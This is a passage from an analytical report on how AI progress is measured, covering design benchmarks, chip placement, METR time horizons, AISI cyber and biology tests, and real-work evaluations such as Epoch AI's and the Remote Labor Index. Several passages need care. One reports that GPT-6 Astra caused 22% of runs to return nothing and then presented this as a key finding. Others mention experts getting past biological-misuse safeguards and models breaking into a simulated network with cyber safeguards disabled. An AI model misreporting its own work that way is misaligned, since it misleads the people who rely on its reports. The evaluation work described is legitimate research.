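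On the co-authored tasks, the designs from Claude Opus 5.5 in its best harness met 91% of their constraints on average, but only 41.3% of them passed every hard check. Small failure rates compound here as they do in METR's multi-step tasks. If a design has n independent checks and passes each with probability q, its chance of passing all of them is

$$P = q^{\,n}$$

If a design has a 91% chance of passing each of nine independent checks, the probability P that it passes all nine is 0.91⁹, or 43%. At 98% per check, P is 0.98⁹, or 83%. A gain of 7 percentage points per check therefore nearly doubles the share of acceptable designs.

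| Chance of passing each check | All of 9 checks | All of 30 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13% | 0.1% |
| 91% | 43% | 6% |
| 95% | 63% | 21% |
| 98% | 83% | 55% |
| 99% | 91% | 74% |

The effect is stronger with more checks. A model that improved from 80% to 91% per check would appear to improve a lot on designs with nine checks and very little on designs with 30. If it then improved from 91% to 98%, its pass rate would rise more on the designs with 30 checks, from 6% to 55%.

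Steady progress can therefore look like a breakthrough followed by a slowdown. Suppose the failure rate per check halves every year, from 36% to 18%, 9%, 4.5% and 2.25%. The share of designs that pass all nine checks would then be 2%, 17%, 43%, 66% and 81%. This share rises most between the second and third years and by less each year after that, even though the failure rate per check falls by the same factor every year.

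The figure of nine checks is only illustrative. The co-authored tasks have about 30 constraints each, but many are soft, such as rules about documentation, and a design can fail those and still pass every hard check.

Real checks are also not independent. An agent that reads an outdated drawing may fail five checks on one design. When failures cluster like this, they affect fewer designs, so more designs pass every check. Conflicting requirements can have the opposite effect, because correcting one fault may cause another. If each of nine checks has a 91% pass rate, the share of designs that pass all nine could be anywhere from 19%, if no design fails more than one check, to 91%, if all the failures fall on the same designs. At 98% the range is only 82% to 98%, so the assumption of independence matters much less for a very reliable model.

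PLE's mean score partly obscures these jumps because unsafe designs can still earn up to 40% of the credit. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48.0% on the co-authored tasks. If the scoring formula applied to all of these tasks, 36 of those points would come from meeting 91% of the constraints and 12 from the quality of safe designs. Dividing those 12 points by the share of safe designs gives an average O′ of about 0.47.

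A future model that passed every check with the same average quality would score about 68%. Its mean score would have risen by 20 points, but the share of its designs that passed every hard check would have risen by almost 59 points. A developer could report either number as the rate of progress. The share of fully compliant designs and the failure rate per check are more useful for planning. The share of compliant designs shows how much work an engineer would have to send back, and the failure rate per check gives an earlier sign that this share is about to rise.

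雷峰网's headline goes too far in the other direction by equating 91% with zero. A design with one known fault may be quick to repair. But if nobody knows where the fault is, an engineer has to check the whole design, which could take nearly as long as creating it.

### The dispute over chip placement

Whether an AI system has beaten the experts can also depend on which alternative the researchers compared it with and how hard they tried to make that alternative work. The best-known case in engineering design is a dispute over chip placement, which involves arranging a chip's large blocks to keep the wiring short and uncongested.

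Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* in 2021 that an agent trained by reinforcement learning could place the blocks of a chip in under six hours. The agent first practised on other chip designs, a step called pre-training. The researchers found its layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers in power use, performance and area. RePlAce, an academic placement program, did worse in the same comparison. Google used the method for its own AI chips.

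Critics thought that the agent should have been compared with stronger methods. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt missing parts of Google's published code and tested it on public chip designs against a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and accepts bad ones less and less often. These alternatives usually matched or beat Google's method. Another group at Google had earlier reached a similar conclusion about simulated annealing, and in 2024 the chip-design researcher Igor Markov argued that the original claims did not hold up.

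Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego team had not tested the same method. The team had skipped pre-training, stopped training too early and used older chip technology. It had also used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many graphics processors. Goldie and colleagues pointed out that Google had used the method in three generations of its chips.

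Both sides had a reasonable complaint. An agent without pre-training is a poor test of a method that relies on it, but Google did not release a pre-trained version until 2024, so the San Diego team could not have downloaded one. Google's use of the layouts is good evidence that they work, but it does not show that a well-tuned conventional program would have done worse. A fair test would give each method the same designs and an agreed budget that includes pre-training, and let each side tune its own program.

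The same problem can affect a benchmark score. In the cable example, the agent's $125,000 layout had an O′ of 0.47 because the naive layout cost $160,000. If the task's developer had used a better reference layout that cost $130,000, O′ would have been 0.13 and the total score for the same design would have fallen from 68% to 48%.

### Why the three benchmarks do not form one trend

The most quotable results from the three benchmarks are 34.4% for EngDesign in September 2025, 97.9% for Frontier-Eng in April 2026 and 50.6% for PLE in October 2026. On a single chart, they would show AI mastering engineering in seven months and then forgetting half of it. The numbers measure different things:

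| | EngDesign | Frontier-Eng | PLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 101 | 47 | 85 |
| Tasks in professional physical engineering, as Han and colleagues count them | 13 | 3 | 85 |
| Starting point | Written brief | Working design | Project folder |
| Grader's feedback during the task | None in the main test | After every attempt | None |
| Meaning of the percentage | Attempts that met every requirement | Tasks where the best agent beat the starting design | Average credit, including partial credit |

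The studies also tested different sets of models. None of the models in Guo and colleagues' main results appears in the PLE results, and Han and colleagues did not test GPT-5.4, which scored highest on Frontier-Eng.

Difficulty filters like the one for PLE's co-authored tasks also affect where a series starts. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark of long engineering tasks, accepted only 26 of the roughly 400 tasks that had passed its automatic checks. Its developers acknowledge that their difficulty filter partly explains the low scores.

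A single model's score can vary widely between tests, even within one year. Claude Fable 5 scored 34.9% on PLE but 0.889 out of 1 in JuliaHub's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Fable 5 for Physical AI, which performs best?* (2026). JuliaHub, a software company, tested AI models in its own agent on five modelling and simulation problems. The grader simulates the model that the agent submits and compares the result with a known correct one. The agent does not have to search a project folder or balance cost against building codes.

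Running the same models on all three benchmarks would link their results at a modest cost. At $17.18 per task, three runs of Claude Opus 5.5 on all of PLE cost about $4,400. EngDesign has 67 tasks that need no commercial software, so adding recent models to its results should be fairly easy. Testing human engineers would cost more, but it would fill a more important gap. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Han and colleagues report how a practising engineer would score under the same rules and time limit. Without those scores, even a long series of AI results would not show how close the models are to expert level.

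## How the pace compares across domains

Comparing design with cybersecurity or driving is even harder than comparing design benchmarks with one another, because it requires a unit that applies to very different tasks. The usual unit is the time people take to complete a task, a measure METR extended from software to other fields in 2025.

### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, covers nine existing benchmarks. They test competition maths (MATH and Mock AIME), science questions (GPQA Diamond), programming (LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified), operating a computer through its screen (OSWorld), questions about videos (Video-MME), robot manipulation (RLBench) and Tesla's driving software.

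METR relied mostly on published scores. For many benchmarks these give only a model's overall result, not which tasks it solved, so METR could not fit its usual curve. It assumed instead that success falls with task length as steeply as on its own software tasks, where doubling the length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. It then searched for the horizon h that would produce the published score s:

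$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.6\,(\log_2 h-\log_2 t_i)}}$$

Here N is the number of tasks and t_i is the human time for task i. METR also allowed for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

If half of a benchmark's tasks take people 10 minutes and the other half take 40, a model that scores 50% has a horizon of 20 minutes, whatever the slope. A model that scores 80% on the same benchmark gets a horizon of 112 minutes with the assumed slope, but 57 minutes if success actually falls twice as steeply with task length. The method is therefore unreliable when the horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length. On METR's own software tasks, its estimates were within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25%.

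Some of the human times were rough too. For MATH, METR's Thomas Kwa answered 28 timed questions and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, Kwa estimated 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on practice for job interviews.

METR's announcement of the results, reproduced in *Jolting hypothesis confirmed* (Orban, 2025), gives a median doubling time of about 4 months and a range of 2.5 to 17 months. Orban takes this as proof that progress had sped up from a doubling every 7 months. But the 7-month figure came from METR's software tasks since 2019, while the 4-month figure is a median across other benchmarks, so comparing the two does not show that progress sped up on any one benchmark.

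Time horizons in maths, science and programming were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. In computer use they were 40 to 100 times shorter, at around two minutes, but grew at a similar rate. METR put computer use about two years behind the other domains, which is consistent with a 50-fold gap: 5.6 doublings take about 23 months at one doubling every four months.

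Inaccurate mouse clicks explain some of the gap. OSWorld found them in more than 75% of the 550 failures it examined. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where models can read a web page's structure as text.

For driving, METR counted an hour without a disengagement (the driver taking over from the software) as success at an hour-long task. The data came from Tesla owners' reports and tracking apps. If disengagements happen at random, once every k minutes on average, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). This falls to 50% at t = k ln 2, so one disengagement an hour gives a horizon of about 42 minutes. The horizon doubled roughly every 20 months, slightly slower than the slowest rate in METR's announcement. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but could not get suitable data, so this trend shows Tesla's pace rather than the frontier's.

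On Video-MME, video length barely predicted difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, so METR left Video-MME out of the main comparison. A viewer can skip to the relevant part of a long video, and a question about it doesn't necessarily take more steps to answer. METR also tested GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from another video benchmark that marks which segments are needed for each answer. The length of those segments had little or no effect on the score.

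METR still refers readers to the 2025 study for domains outside software. It has updated its software measurements but has not published matching updates for the other fields.

### Biology, chemistry and cybersecurity

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models in fields where misuse could do serious harm. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of work with more than 30 systems. AISI's biology and chemistry tests each have over 280 open-ended questions. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

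In 2022, models scored about 40% below the biologists. Models passed the biologists in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored 60% above them. Absolute scores rose from roughly 23% to 61%. Chemistry was behind but catching up quickly.

The different human baselines make the two fields hard to compare. A model that scored 60% on both tests would score 58% higher than the biologists but only 25% higher than the chemists. A perfect score would be 163% higher than the biologists' score and 108% higher than the chemists'. Part of the lead in biology could therefore come from the biologists' lower score.

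In cybersecurity, the best models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks, which require less than a year of experience, rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years of experience. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months, which AISI described as an upper bound. Progress in software was similar. Models completed under 5% of hour-long tasks in late 2023 and over 40% by mid-2025.

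The eight-month figure is now out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, based on an 80% success rate and a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. Leaving out any single model gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above this trend, but AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

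An independent estimate gives a slightly slower pace. Lyptus Research, working with ten security professionals, found that AI offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

The token budget matters at least as much as the choice of tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that the past year's trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. Steepening a trend by that much would shorten a 4.7-month doubling time to 2.9 months. The larger budget also raises the frontier's 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first, and newer models make better use of the extra tokens. Testers who keep the budget fixed for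 consistency will therefore underestimate both the level of capability and its rate of growth.

The latest result shows a large jump but gives no doubling time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a simulated network with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both GPT-6 models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. As with hard checks in design, modest gains at each step of a long attack could produce a jump like this.

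### Learning during a task

All these tests measure what a model can do within a set budget. *EdgeBench* (2026), published by the Chinese company ByteDance in July, measures how quickly an agent improves while it works. Its 134 tasks include scientific analysis, software, optimisation and games, and take human experts an average of 57 hours. Agents have at least 12 hours for each task, during which they can test their work locally and submit drafts to a hidden grader.

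Learning speed is the number of points a model gains in its first two hours on a task. A model that could already solve a task would score well without learning anything. To limit this problem, the developers used 18 tasks where different models' first attempts scored about the same, averaging 6.9 points out of 100. Learning speed rose about eightfold in the 221 days between the releases of GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. These two models alone give a doubling time of 74 days, but a line fitted through the leading models gives about three months.

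An agent's best score also rises when it gets more attempts. The developers tested this with Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. One continuous 12-hour run averaged 43.0 points, while the best of six separate two-hour attempts averaged 36.1. Experience therefore added about 7 points, but separate attempts alone would have achieved most of the score. The developers did not report the same comparison for older models, so the three-month figure may reflect both faster learning and better guesses. A larger share of newer models' submissions improved the score, which fits either explanation.

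An agent's learning speed on these tasks also cannot keep doubling for long, because an agent that starts at 7 points can gain at most 93. The result may not extend to learning over repeated attempts, since models barely improved with practice at Epoch AI's board game.

### Which rates can be compared

The table puts these rates next to Playground's figures for robots.

| Domain | Quantity | Unit | Doubling time | Period | Source |
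|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% time horizon | Human working time | 4.3 months | Since 2023 | METR |
| Competition maths (Mock AIME) | 50% time horizon | Human working time | About 3 months | Up to mid-2025 | METR |
| Computer use | 50% time horizon | Human working time | Similar to software | Up to March 2025 | METR |
| Cybersecurity | 80% time horizon | Human working time | 4.7 months | Late 2024 to February 2026 | AISI |
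| Cybersecurity | 50% time horizon | Human working time | 5.7 months | Since 2024 | The Decoder |
| Driving (Tesla) | Drive with an even chance of no disengagement | Driving time | About 20 months | Up to mid-2025 | METR |
| Robots | Best system's odds of outscoring π0 | Odds | About 5 months, but 5 weeks since September 2026 | October 2024 to November 2026 | Playground |
| Learning during a task | Gain in two hours | Points out of 100 | About 3 months | September 2025 to April 2026 | *EdgeBench* |
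| Biology questions | Score relative to people with PhDs | Percent | None (40% below to 60% above) | 2022 to 2025 | AISI |

Software and cybersecurity are the easiest to compare. AISI recalculated METR's software trend since late 2024 at an 80% success rate and got a doubling time of 4.2 months, compared with its own estimate of 4.7 months for cybersecurity. The difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The maths and computer-use rows use the same unit, but their data end in 2025, so they should be compared with software over the same period.

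The driving row measures reliability, so it does not use the same unit as the other rows. Doubling Tesla's horizon means halving the rate of disengagements. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one, and a ten-hour drive is similarly close to ten one-hour drives. Software may well be improving faster than driving, but the ratio of their doubling times, 20 months to 4.3, does not show how much faster.

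The robot, learning and biology rows are each comparable only with later results on the same scale, so the figure of five weeks for robots does not mean that progress is faster there than in cybersecurity, where the figure is 4.7 months. Engineering design has no row because its benchmarks give scores but no comparable rate.

### Why the rates differ

Time horizons are growing at similar rates in most domains, probably because the same general-purpose models are tested in all of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that 46% of the growth in software horizons came from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power. Both would help in many fields, so the differences between domains need other explanations.

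**Ease of checking.** A program that can score answers provides a reward for training and lets an agent correct its own mistakes. AISI found that larger token budgets helped most in coding, cybersecurity and maths, where agents can check their work. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. These results are good evidence about the value of extra computing during a task, but they do not show that healthcare scores rise more slowly from one model to the next.

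*EdgeBench* allows a rough test, because it gives scores for two successive OpenAI models after 12 hours:

| Task family | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | 27.9 | 33.6 | 5.7 |
| Games | 29.0 | 39.1 | 10.1 |
| Science and machine learning | 33.5 | 44.3 | 10.8 |
| Professional knowledge work | 38.8 | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Formal maths | 40.8 | 50.0 | 9.2 |
| Software | 54.1 | 65.0 | 10.9 |

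Scores rose less in knowledge work, which graders mark against written criteria, than in most of the task families that a program can score. But they rose least in optimisation, which a program can score exactly, so exact scoring isn't enough on its own to produce large gains. However, the families use different scoring scales, and service problems may have lowered some of GPT-5.4's scores.

**Speed of feedback.** In one *EdgeBench* task, an agent reconstructed the analysis of a gravitational-wave signal. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours, and only 27 of them raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. If each submission had required a day in a laboratory, the same search would have taken more than seven months. In driving, feedback also becomes scarcer as the system improves. Collecting 100 disengagements takes about 100 hours of driving if they occur once an hour, but 10,000 hours if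 they occur once every 100 hours. This may partly explain Tesla's slow pace, although METR's data cannot separate it from the company's other difficulties.

Models learn a great deal about biology and programming from their training text, but that text contains little practice in moving a mouse or gripping a cup. Different training is also a likely reason that, on *EdgeBench*, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 beat GPT-5.4 by 4.7 points in knowledge work but trailed it by 16 in formal maths. A general difference in ability would not reverse the order, though the two models also used different harnesses, which could also have contributed.

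**Developers' attention** seems to affect the pace of progress, and some of the clearest evidence comes from safeguards. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to get around one model's protections against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for another model released six months later. Protections against other kinds of misuse had improved much less, and more capable models were not reliably better protected. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort companies put into them. Effort may also explain why robot control scores jumped in November after a slow year. Playground suspects that AI companies had begun to train for it. Attention is hard to separate from training data, because a company that cares about a field will buy or create data for it.

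**Hardware.** *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) argues that software happens to meet conditions that help AI agents succeed, while other domains meet them only partly. For example, a coding agent can use 20 times as many tokens on a hard problem, but a car has to react in time using its onboard computer. But hardware does not explain the recent jump in robotics. The success rate on XDOF's two-armed robots doubled with no change of robot, so the robots were evidently capable of more than earlier models achieved with them.

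Attention and data together seem to explain the most, since they can account for sudden changes within a field. Checking, feedback and hardware change more slowly, so they better explain lasting differences, such as the one between driving and software.

### Whether lagging domains catch up

If companies focus on whatever their models do badly, the domains that start behind should improve faster. Robotics has fit this idea since September, but it was also behind in the year to August 2026, when Playground's index rose slowly. Computer use does not fit in the 2025 data either, because its horizon grew at about the same rate as software's. METR said it had too few domains with short horizons to tell whether such domains would catch up or stagnate.

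The *EdgeBench* scores show the opposite pattern. Software started highest and gained the most points, while optimisation started lowest and gained the fewest. This is weak evidence because it covers only six families and one pair of models, but it does not suggest that families with lower starting scores are catching up.

Measurement error can also make lagging domains appear to catch up when they do not. Some domains look far behind partly because their first measurement happened to be too low. The next measurement will probably be less unlucky, so their growth will look too fast. If the true differences between domains and the errors both follow bell curves, a domain that appears to start d doublings below average will on average show this much false growth:

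$$\text{false growth} = d\,\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_d^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

Here σ_d is the true spread between domains and σ_e is the typical error in the first measurement, both in doublings. Suppose the true spread is 3 doublings, a domain appears to start 5 doublings behind (32 times shorter), and every domain really gains 3 doublings in a year. If the typical error is a factor of two, or 1 doubling, the false growth is half a doubling, and the domain appears to grow 17% faster than it does. If the typical error is a factor of four, the domain appears to grow about 50% faster. An error in the human times would mostly cancel out.

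Saturation has a similar effect. A domain at 95% can gain only 5 more points, so a domain at 40% will almost inevitably close the gap, regardless of how the underlying abilities change. This is a reason to be cautious about chemistry catching up with biology in AISI's results. METR also suspects a selection effect, since people may create benchmarks for fields that are about to improve, and a lagging field that nobody expects to improve may never get one.

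Measuring the lag in months avoids the ceiling problem if the tests are hard enough. In July 2026, AISI measured the lag between developers in cybersecurity. It found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in earlier tests. This is evidence that open-weight developers are catching up on the same tasks, but it doesn't show whether one domain is catching up with another.

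The same approach would work for computer use, which had a two-minute horizon in March 2025. If that horizon has since doubled every 3.6 to 4 months, like software's, it should now be about 75 to 115 minutes. A much longer horizon would show that computer use was catching up with software. OSWorld's tasks are too short to test this, because Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* puts the median human time for them at about 112 seconds. Testers would need computer tasks that take people several hours.

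## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

Nearly all of these rates come from test tasks with complete instructions and a way to score the result. Office work rarely has both, so models may do worse at a job than on a benchmark, much as controllers often do worse on real equipment than in a simulator.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested whether benchmark gains carry over to real work by giving models the work that its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the standard for employees on any task.

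Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, which had 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the context a new hire would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help. Staff graded the work by hand against the criteria they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely automate the task.

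In November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the 11 tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 17-point gap is uncertain because there are so few tasks. If the gap had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its average would run from about zero to 34 points.

The October scores also suggest that the index is a poor guide to this kind of work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%. If the tasks and grading stayed the same between rounds, Anthropic's score rose 17 points and OpenAI's did not change, even though both companies' new models scored higher on the index than their earlier ones.

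Many of the failures were in judgement, as in METR's tasks on evaluation design and philosophy. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported this as a key finding about the models it was testing. In November, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main result. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so an automatic grader might have missed some of these faults.

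The finding that no model passed any task slightly understates what the models can do. Before the October round, Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. In November, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

A model's draft can fail a benchmark task and still save time. Suppose a report takes an analyst eight hours to write. If checking the model's draft takes one hour and repairing it takes four, using the draft saves three hours. If the repairs take eight hours, it adds an hour. The rubric score does not distinguish these cases, because a missed criterion may reflect either a mislabelled axis or a worthless experiment.

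### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI agents on projects that clients paid for. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 past projects from freelancers on Upwork, such as animating a set of earbuds or drawing interior designs for a flat. The agent gets the client's brief and files. Human judges compare its work with what the freelancer delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they find the agent's work at least as good. According to Scale AI, the projects took freelancers an average of 28.9 hours and had an average price of $632.60, but the medians are 11.5 hours and $200.

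| Date | Best automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | 4% | About 10 |
| Mid-2026 | Under 5% | Under 12 |
| October 2026 | 21.25% | 51 |

The mid-2026 figure comes from HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, which says the rate had barely moved since the launch. The rate then more than quadrupled within months. On the Scale Labs leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 51 projects to 50.

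Some of the early failures came from the harness. Brand and Burnham (2026) say in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that agents originally had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Photoshop would not run on the test's Linux desktop, and one harness steered agents towards a video generator that garbled text. The developers later installed more software and extended the time limit, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4%. Better tools alone therefore helped little at that point, though they may have helped later models more.

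RLI scores are still far below what METR's software tasks would suggest. GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours on those tasks. With METR's usual slope, it should have about a 75% chance of completing an RLI project of median length, which is 11.5 hours, but it succeeded on only 21% of projects. If every project took the median time, that success rate would imply a horizon of about 2.5 hours, 16 times shorter than on METR's tasks. The two tests cover different work. RLI's developers mostly chose projects that people can judge by eye, and models are generally weaker with images than with text.

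Task length is also a poor guide to difficulty when some tasks are tidier than others. Brand and Burnham compared RLI with two other benchmarks in February. On GDPval, where tasks take people seven hours on average and come with all the necessary information, the best model won or tied 74% of comparisons. On APEX-Agents, a test of work in banking, consulting and law, the best model scored 30%, although the tasks take only two hours. APEX-Agents puts the relevant files among duplicates and unrelated projects. Its developers also revised the tasks to make them harder for models, so the clutter may explain only part of the difference in scores.

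In all three benchmarks, the agent has to submit its final work after reading one brief, whereas a freelancer can ask what the client wants and show a draft. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that, as scores rise, AI will become more useful for isolated tasks but won't eliminate whole jobs, and that people will spend more time planning, delegating and checking.

### Naam's comparison with company data

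In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap between benchmark results and real work directly by comparing time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates come from converting the models' index scores into METR time horizons. At 80% success, they are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of very fast progress, are 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's.

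Naam also gives ratios of 133 and 177, based on an estimated frontier of 26.7 hours on 1 September. These figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. With the 12-minute horizon, the ratio of 33 corresponds to a benchmark estimate of about 6.6 hours.

The lower pair of ratios fits METR's measurements better. If METR's 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of roughly 7 to 10 hours, which is 33 to 50 times OpenAI's figure. The 26.7-hour estimate is therefore probably too long, which would make the ratios of 133 and 177 too high.

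The size of the gap depends on what each company counts as a task and as a success. The Google figures come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI figures come from *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's report on how coding agents affect its own research, in which the tasks are jobs that researchers delegated to agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen says in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that they did so without human help.

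Human help can make a big difference to the success rate. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's success charts in a September report excluded uncertain outcomes, and more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. Suppose that of 100 delegated tasks, 40 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, and that half the successes needed help. The success rate is 50% without the uncertain tasks, 40% with them, and 20% if only unaided successes count. With METR's usual slope, a drop from 50% to 20% makes the time horizon five times shorter. METR's agents work alone, so its results should be compared with unaided successes.

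An average also hides large differences between types of task. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. A company whose researchers delegate mostly routine checks would get a much longer horizon with the same agents.

### How much of the gap comes from context

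One reply to Naam is that real tasks depend on context that tests don't require. An OpenAI researcher knows the codebase, remembers which experiments failed and can guess what a colleague wants. An agent without this knowledge does worse on the real task than on a self-contained test.

Context also affects the human times. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers who knew the code. If OpenAI's task lengths are the times its own researchers would need, OpenAI would assign the same work a much shorter length than METR would. Dividing the ratio of 33 by 5 to 18 leaves a gap of about 2 to 7 times. This correction is very rough, but it could account for most of the gap.

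It would not make the agents more useful to OpenAI. A company deciding whether to delegate a job cares how long its own staff would take, so 12 minutes is the relevant figure. Context also can't explain the low scores on RLI, because the freelancers knew little more about the client than what was in the brief.

In an addendum, Naam answers another objection, that some real tasks are impossible, sometimes because the request rests on a mistake or the necessary data doesn't exist. People had completed most of METR's original tasks, so few of them can be impossible, and METR's curve can approach 100% success on short tasks. A curve based on company data can't, because that data includes impossible tasks.

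If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With METR's usual slope, this cuts its 80% horizon to a fifth of its length, but its 50% horizon only to two-thirds. If 20% of the tasks are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon.

OpenAI's data fit this pattern. If the 46% success rate applies to a typical three-hour task, the agents' 50% horizon is about 2.5 hours. METR's 50% horizon of 40 hours is 16 times as long, while the gap at 80% is at least 33 times. Other unusually hard tasks would have the same effect, so the pattern does not show how many tasks are impossible. An agent that fails an impossible task should get credit only if it recognises the problem and says so.

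### Whether the gap is constant

Like a constant error in the human times, a constant gap would leave the rate of progress unchanged. Let k be the benchmark horizon divided by the real-work horizon. If k is constant, both horizons have the same doubling time T, and real work reaches any given horizon later by

$$\text{delay} = T \log_2 k$$

With a doubling time of 3.6 months and a ratio of 33, the delay is about 18 months. With the older doubling time of seven months, the delay is nearly three years. A plan based on benchmarks would then assume the right rate of progress but expect gains in real work too early.

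Naam argues that the gap is widening. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, he says, grew far more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If he is right, the constant-gap reply fails. The ratio k then has its own doubling time:

$$\frac{1}{T_k} = \frac{1}{T_{\text{benchmark}}} - \frac{1}{T_{\text{real}}}$$

For example, if benchmark horizons double every 3.6 months and real-work horizons every seven months, the ratio between them, k, doubles about every 7.4 months. At the real-work rate, OpenAI's horizon would take 37 months to grow from 12 minutes to an eight-hour working day, compared with 19 months at the benchmark rate.

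Four months is too short to settle this. In the example, k would grow by only about 45% between June and October, and the uncertainty in METR's recent horizons is much larger than that. Naam's benchmark figures are also extrapolations. If they rose faster than METR's measurements, the gap in his charts would widen even if the gap between measured benchmark results and real work did not.

A change in which tasks are delegated could produce the same result. Suppose that in June agents succeed on 80% of routine tasks and 25% of hard ones, and that 80% of the delegated tasks are routine. Their overall success rate is 69%. By October they succeed on 85% and 35%, but researchers now trust them with more hard tasks, so only half of the delegated tasks are routine. The overall rate falls to 60%, although the agents are better at both kinds. Researchers probably do delegate harder work as agents improve,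 and grouping tasks by length removes this effect only if tasks of a given length stay equally hard over time.

RLI allows a comparison over a longer period because its projects come from a fixed set. In late 2025, the best agent's 2.5% success rate implied a horizon of about 10 minutes, compared with 214 minutes for GPT-5 on METR's tasks, a ratio of 21. By autumn 2026 the ratio was 16. This roughly constant gap depends on how steeply success on RLI is assumed to fall with project length. If it falls twice as steeply, the ratio instead rises from about 2.6 to 7.5. Results for each project, along with its human time, would show which slope is right.

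Errors in METR's tasks may also affect some lengths more than others. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that people with the right expertise would complete the long tasks much faster but could hardly speed up the short ones. If so, the range of task lengths would be narrower and the doubling time longer. Suppose that experts would cut a five-hour task to one hour but leave a one-minute task unchanged. Going from the shorter task to the longer one would then take 5.9 doublings instead of 8.2, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would become five months. That is a substantial correction, but progress would still be fast.

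Witkin points out that no model in METR's original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which are closer to real work. However, Kwa and colleagues, who ran the study, found no sign that progress was slower on that half. This supports the view that the gap between performance on benchmarks and on real work is roughly constant, although even the messier tasks were neat enough for a program to score.

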